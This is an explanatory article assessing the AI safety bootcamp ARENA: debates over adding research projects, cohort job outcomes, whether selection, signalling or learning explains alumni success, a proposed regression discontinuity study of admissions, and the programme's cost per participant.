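TheManxLoiner also thinks that most participants are already halfway to being researchers and could manage a solid project without ARENA. Whether that is true depends a lot on the cohort. ARENA counted eight alignment researchers among the 28 people in the fifth cohort, but only one among 27 in the sixth and three among 29 in the seventh. In the eighth, almost a third came from safety work or fellowships, yet the cohort as a whole rated its own skills low at the start, which ARENA attributes to the many doctoral researchers from other fields. Those researchers presumably knew how to design an experiment and came for the machine learning, so the notebooks may have suited them.

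The proposal would also save less staff time than it first appears. TheManxLoiner first argued that it would be easier to scale because it would not need TAs. ARENA trains about 75 people a year, compared with more than 200 at MATS. Hindmarch replied that TAs were not the main obstacle to growth, and that open-ended projects would probably need more TA help if early-stage people took part. Another commenter expected participants to be rusty, to lose hours to software problems and to need projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals. The capstones support these objections, since even the strong chess project relied on the TAs and an outside researcher. TheManxLoiner accepted Hindmarch's account and edited the post to say that scalability was no longer an important part of the case.

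Hindmarch also objected that many programmes already offer research projects while relatively few teach the engineering skills, so converting one of those few might add little. Another commenter suggested that a programme that already focuses on research would be a better place to try the sprints. Hindmarch, an ARBOx organiser and a third commenter all liked the idea of week-long projects, but as something separate from ARENA or a next step after it.

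TheManxLoiner says the central question is whether four short projects would help participants more than the present course does, and admits to having offered little evidence that they would beyond the advice of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Nanda recommends studying the relevant material first and then starting small projects. This advice fits the proposal only if participants have learned the material before they arrive. Hindmarch agrees that the projects would probably be more effective for people who had, but doubts that enough of them would apply.

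Nobody in the thread seriously disputes that research takes judgement that exercises with known answers don't teach, and the capstones support this. It is much less clear that participants could do without the exercises, so the case for more project time is stronger than the case for replacing the course. ARENA could test more project time on a small scale. The evals week would be a sensible place to start, because its exercises need work anyway and designing a good eval is already close to research. ARENA could teach the basics in a day or two and give pairs the rest of the week to build their own eval, with a TA to question whether it measures what they think it does.

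## Does attending help people enter AI safety work?

ARENA wants to speed up people's move into AI safety as well as teach them, so its closing survey also asks about jobs. On the last day of the eighth cohort, ARENA counted the 26 participants as follows:

| Position on the last day | People |
|---|---|
| Had a confirmed full-time AI safety job starting within four months | 6 |
| In at least one hiring process | 6 |
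| Applying for jobs | 8 |
| Planning to apply | 5 |
| Not planning to apply | 1 |

The last person was heading for work where AI safety overlaps with biosecurity, so even they weren't going far.

Nearly half the cohort had a job or were in a hiring process, but most of these opportunities had little to do with the course. All six people with jobs had received their offers before it began. The course may still have helped them do those jobs better, which ARENA gave as the main reason people with offers had joined the fifth cohort. Of the six people in hiring processes, two said the opportunity came directly from being at ARENA or LISA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", meaning that they wouldn't have happened without the course, although neither person had been hired yet. The other 13 people had only applications or plans, so these two are the only job prospects ARENA can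 claim from this cohort so far.

Earlier cohorts look similar.

| Cohort | Participants | Confirmed full-time jobs | Openings that participants traced to ARENA | Confidence that AI safety is the right field, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | 28 | 8, most from before the course | none reported | 7.9 to 8.4 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 27 | 4 | 1 part-time job, at least 2 hiring processes | 7.7 to 8.4 |
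| ARENA 7.0 | 29 | none reported | 1 hiring process | 8.3 to 8.7 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 26 | 6, all from before the course | 2 hiring processes | 7.4 to 8.7 |

The 82 people surveyed in the last three cohorts credited ARENA with a total of one part-time job and at least five hiring processes. The true totals are probably higher, because hiring often takes months and the surveys end on the last day of the program. When advertising the seventh cohort, ARENA said that alumni had become MATS fellows and engineers at Apollo Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and METR (which measures what AI systems can do), but it didn't say how many.

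A list of successful alumni also can't show what ARENA contributed. Liza Tennant attended the fifth cohort in spring 2025 and was a researcher at Google DeepMind by September. But she already knew reinforcement learning well enough to give a guest talk on it during the course.

### Career confidence

Participants' confidence that AI safety was the right field rose by 1.3 points in the eighth cohort and 0.4 in the seventh. ARENA takes the larger rise as a sign that the course helps people test whether the field suits them. But both cohorts finished at 8.7, so the eighth rose more only because it started lower. It had more academics from other fields, who may have had more doubts at the start.

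An average can also hide people who became less sure. Eighteen of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly, and four called the change significant. ARENA says it would be equally useful for someone to learn that the work doesn't suit them, which seems right, since finding out takes only five weeks. An organiser wrote that two of the 33 people in the fourth cohort had turned against working in AI safety by the end.

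People can find out whether research suits them without going to London. McKenna, who was studying ARENA's materials alone, disliked most of the tasks involved in applying for research fellowships and began to suspect that pure research was a bad fit. McKenna stopped applying for new fellowships and decided to explore other careers, but still planned to finish ARENA.

### Alumni looking back

Few alumni have publicly described how ARENA affected their careers. One of them, sturb, most valued the confidence to pursue research, the validation of getting in, relationships with other participants, and contact with the people at LISA, and did not list technical skills. People in the sixth cohort had given a similar answer on their last day, when ARENA counted 14 mentions of personal connections, 13 of confidence and 11 of skills.

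The fullest account of what happened after the program is *Retrospective 12 [sic] Months Since MIRI*, by someone who attended the third cohort in January 2024. The writer had spent a year contracting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks most other AI safety research has little chance of working. They then spent about three months trying to decide on their own whether MIRI was right. By the end they were getting very little done and dreaded sitting down at their desk, so they gave up on the question and looked for somewhere to improve their engineering skills.

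ARENA did improve it, and the writer recommends the course for that, but the conversations at LISA mattered more. Explaining half-formed ideas to new people helped the writer turn them into a research question, and a researcher from Apollo offered to spend a weekend building a first version of the experiment. The writer then led the project through SPAR, a programme that supplied four mentees. During a second round that summer, they got a job in AI security at the Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

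This is the clearest public example of ARENA changing what someone worked on, because the writer describes each step from the office to the project. The evidence that ARENA led to the job is weaker, because the writer already had experience at MIRI, doesn't say how they got the job, and thinks luck played a large part in the year. The writer might have had the same conversations with just a desk at LISA, although they also found it a relief to have engineering to concentrate on.

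### Selection, signalling or learning?

Alumni could do well because ARENA selects people who would have done well anyway. Employers and fellowships could also treat a place at ARENA as a mark of quality, regardless of what people learned there. Or the course itself could help, by giving people skills, confidence and contacts. More than one of these explanations could be true.

In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, TheManxLoiner argues that the course's biggest benefit to the field seems to be as a signal to other programmes, because many participants have done safety research before they arrive and at least four people from the two-week ARBOx went on to elite fellowships. One joined Anthropic's fellowship, one MATS and two LASR Labs.

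When Hindmarch questioned this, TheManxLoiner conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word, and meant that the four had a very good chance of getting in even without ARBOx because all these programmes select people in similar ways. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the course's name impressed anyone. TheManxLoiner also asked what ARENA's extra three weeks add if ARBOx does help people that much, and recommended ARBOx because it provides much of ARENA's value in 40% of the time.

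Hindmarch agreed that signalling plays some part, as it does for any good programme. But he thought ARBOx was probably a weaker signal than ARENA, so the success of its alumni suggested to him that a structured course makes people better applicants. That inference holds only if the four alumni needed ARBOx to get in, which nobody in the thread could know. Nobody said how many other ARBOx participants had applied for such fellowships and failed.

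In a survey reported by an ARBOx organiser, participants rated their agreement that the course had helped them develop technical skills at 9.15 out of 10 on average, and gave much lower scores to statements about signalling. Those with more research experience found it no less useful for their skills. The organiser thought much of the benefit came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which probably don't grow in proportion to the length of a course. That would explain why participants benefited so much from a two-week course.

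The organiser warned that such answers can mislead, and was running a follow-up after six months. Interpreting the answers about signalling calls for particular caution, because participants can tell what they learned but usually don't know why a selection panel chose them.

Of the 19 people who answered an ARBOx survey, 14 were happy with the programme's two-week length, five wanted it longer and none wanted it shorter. The organiser agreed that ARBOx makes good use of limited time, but someone with five weeks free would probably learn more from ARENA than from ARBOx followed by three weeks of something unspecified.

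Another commenter asked why anyone would attend ARENA after MATS if the point were signalling, since the two together would look no better than MATS alone. TheManxLoiner replied that it could even look worse, because people might wonder why a MATS alumnus needed ARENA. This supports the commenter's argument, because anyone who attends despite that must want something else from the course. The six people in the eighth cohort who already had jobs must also have wanted something else. Signalling could still matter a lot to other participants. ARENA seems to expect some benefit from it, since it began offering a LinkedIn certificate with the fifth cohort, hoping to help people's careers.

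A little evidence comes from MATS, a programme whose participants include ARENA alumni. MATS recommends bootcamps such as ARENA to applicants for developing technical skills, and says its mentors look for things like publications, blog posts and open-source work. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* covers about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and counts the kinds of AI safety activity each ticked on the application form. If a mentor had ranked one applicant and no mentor had ranked another, the count would identify the ranked applicant about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

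So a longer list of activities does little to help people get into MATS. But having ARENA on the list could still help. The count didn't distinguish ARENA from other courses, and a fault in the form made the answers about particular programmes unreliable.

Selection is the hardest explanation to rule out, because ARENA picks people who already seem likely to go into AI safety, and many of them would probably have kept looking for a way in without ARENA. Even TheManxLoiner believes attending helps people, because they work much harder there than they otherwise would. The disagreement is mostly about how large the benefit is and where it comes from.

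### Comparing people near the admission line

Measuring the benefit requires comparing attendees with similar people who didn't attend. Hindmarch says ARENA has done this and found that attending made a difference for applicants on the margin of getting in. If that is right, selection can't fully explain why participants enter AI safety work. But ARENA hasn't published the comparison, so outsiders can't tell how many people it covered or how large the difference was. Hindmarch also acknowledges that signalling could explain the result.

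Other programmes publish no more evidence than ARENA does. In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programmes, including ARENA and MATS. None published a comparison of participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their career claims. The auditor noted that programmes with full reports, such as ARENA and MATS, made more modest claims and mentioned their limitations.

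The auditor proposes a study that programmes could do with records they already have:

1. Take the scores from a past application round and find the line between acceptance and rejection.
2. Pick out the people just above and just below it, who should be about equally able because the scores are imprecise.
3. Check public sources such as LinkedIn to see who is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
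4. Compare the two groups. If attending helps, the share in AI safety work should jump at the line.

The full version, called a regression discontinuity design, also uses people further from the cutoff to estimate how outcomes normally change with the score. A programme would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their information this way, because they supplied it for a different purpose. ARENA could start with its fifth cohort, which it selected in March 2025.

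Evidence from MATS supports the assumption that applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff are similar. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. These findings suggest that small differences in score mean little. They don't show that selection is useless, because they cover only people who were admitted.

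The bigger problem is the number of people. Here is an invented example. Suppose that 18 months later, 60% of 30 attendees and 40% of 30 narrowly rejected applicants work in AI safety. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 30 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 30) ≈ 0.126, or 12.6 percentage points.

The gap of 20 points is about 1.6 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about two before ruling out chance. A study of one cohort could therefore miss even a large benefit. A study would need nearly 100 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of 20 points, and nearly 400 in each group for a gap of ten points. ARENA's last four cohorts had 110 people in total, and many of them were presumably well above the line. The auditor therefore suggests combining several programmes, though this would reveal less about ARENA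 itself.

Rejected applicants may also try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Mentors ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. If people whom ARENA narrowly rejects get in the next time, or go to ARBOx instead, the ARENA study will understate the benefit of attending.

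Even a clear result wouldn't separate learning from signalling, since either could cause the gap. One commenter on the audit suggested an approach that might help, in which a programme draws lots among applicants it considers equally good and gives those who lose a certificate saying they had qualified. Both groups would then have similar proof of their ability, so most of any remaining gap would come from the course.

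### Objections to the audit

A MATS staff member replied that the programme exists mainly to help people progress faster, and only partly to get people hired who otherwise wouldn't be. They also thought the field had too little time before very powerful AI to admit weaker fellows for the sake of an experiment. This is a reasonable objection to choosing fellows by lottery, but it mostly doesn't apply to the auditor's own proposal, which uses past admissions decisions and could also measure how quickly people find their first job.

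An organiser of ML4Good, another AI safety bootcamp, made a more serious objection. They expect the best three people in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, so a study of borderline applicants would miss the people they expect to have the most impact. The auditor answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither had data to support their claim. The former MIRI contractor was already experienced and still got a lot out of ARENA, so it would be a mistake to assume that borderline applicants always benefit most.

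Other commenters pointed out that signalling can be useful in itself, because it saves employers time finding good candidates. But the auditor argued that a new hire adds to the field only if the employer wouldn't otherwise have found someone equally good. Only employers could say who else they would have hired, but this is a real concern for ARENA, which described the job market as highly competitive in its report on the seventh cohort.

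### Is it worth the money?

A commenter on ARENA's report on its fourth cohort complained that nobody could judge the programme's cost-effectiveness without knowing its cost. They also doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way to discover that AI safety isn't for you, compared with a hackathon. The commenter is probably right that a hackathon is cheaper for that purpose alone.

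An organiser replied that ARENA was among the most cost-effective programmes of its kind, because it chose strong people and paid no stipends. They added that four of the 33 participants had moved straight into AI safety roles and 24 more were pursuing them. But the organiser didn't give a total cost, and the job figures don't show what the participants would have done without ARENA.

Another commenter found a public grant of £245,895 for that cohort, or about £7,500 per participant. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists a later grant of £817,200. If that grant paid for the fifth, sixth and seventh cohorts, as ARENA's mention of a "2025 grant period" suggests, it comes to about £9,700 for each of the 84 participants. Both figures are rough, because some of the money may have gone towards the free materials, which many more people use, and neither figure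 includes the income that participants gave up.

ARENA costs £9,700 per participant. Bringing one additional person into AI safety would therefore cost about £29,000 if one in three participants entered the field only because of ARENA, and £97,000 if one in ten did. Nobody has published evidence showing which is closer.
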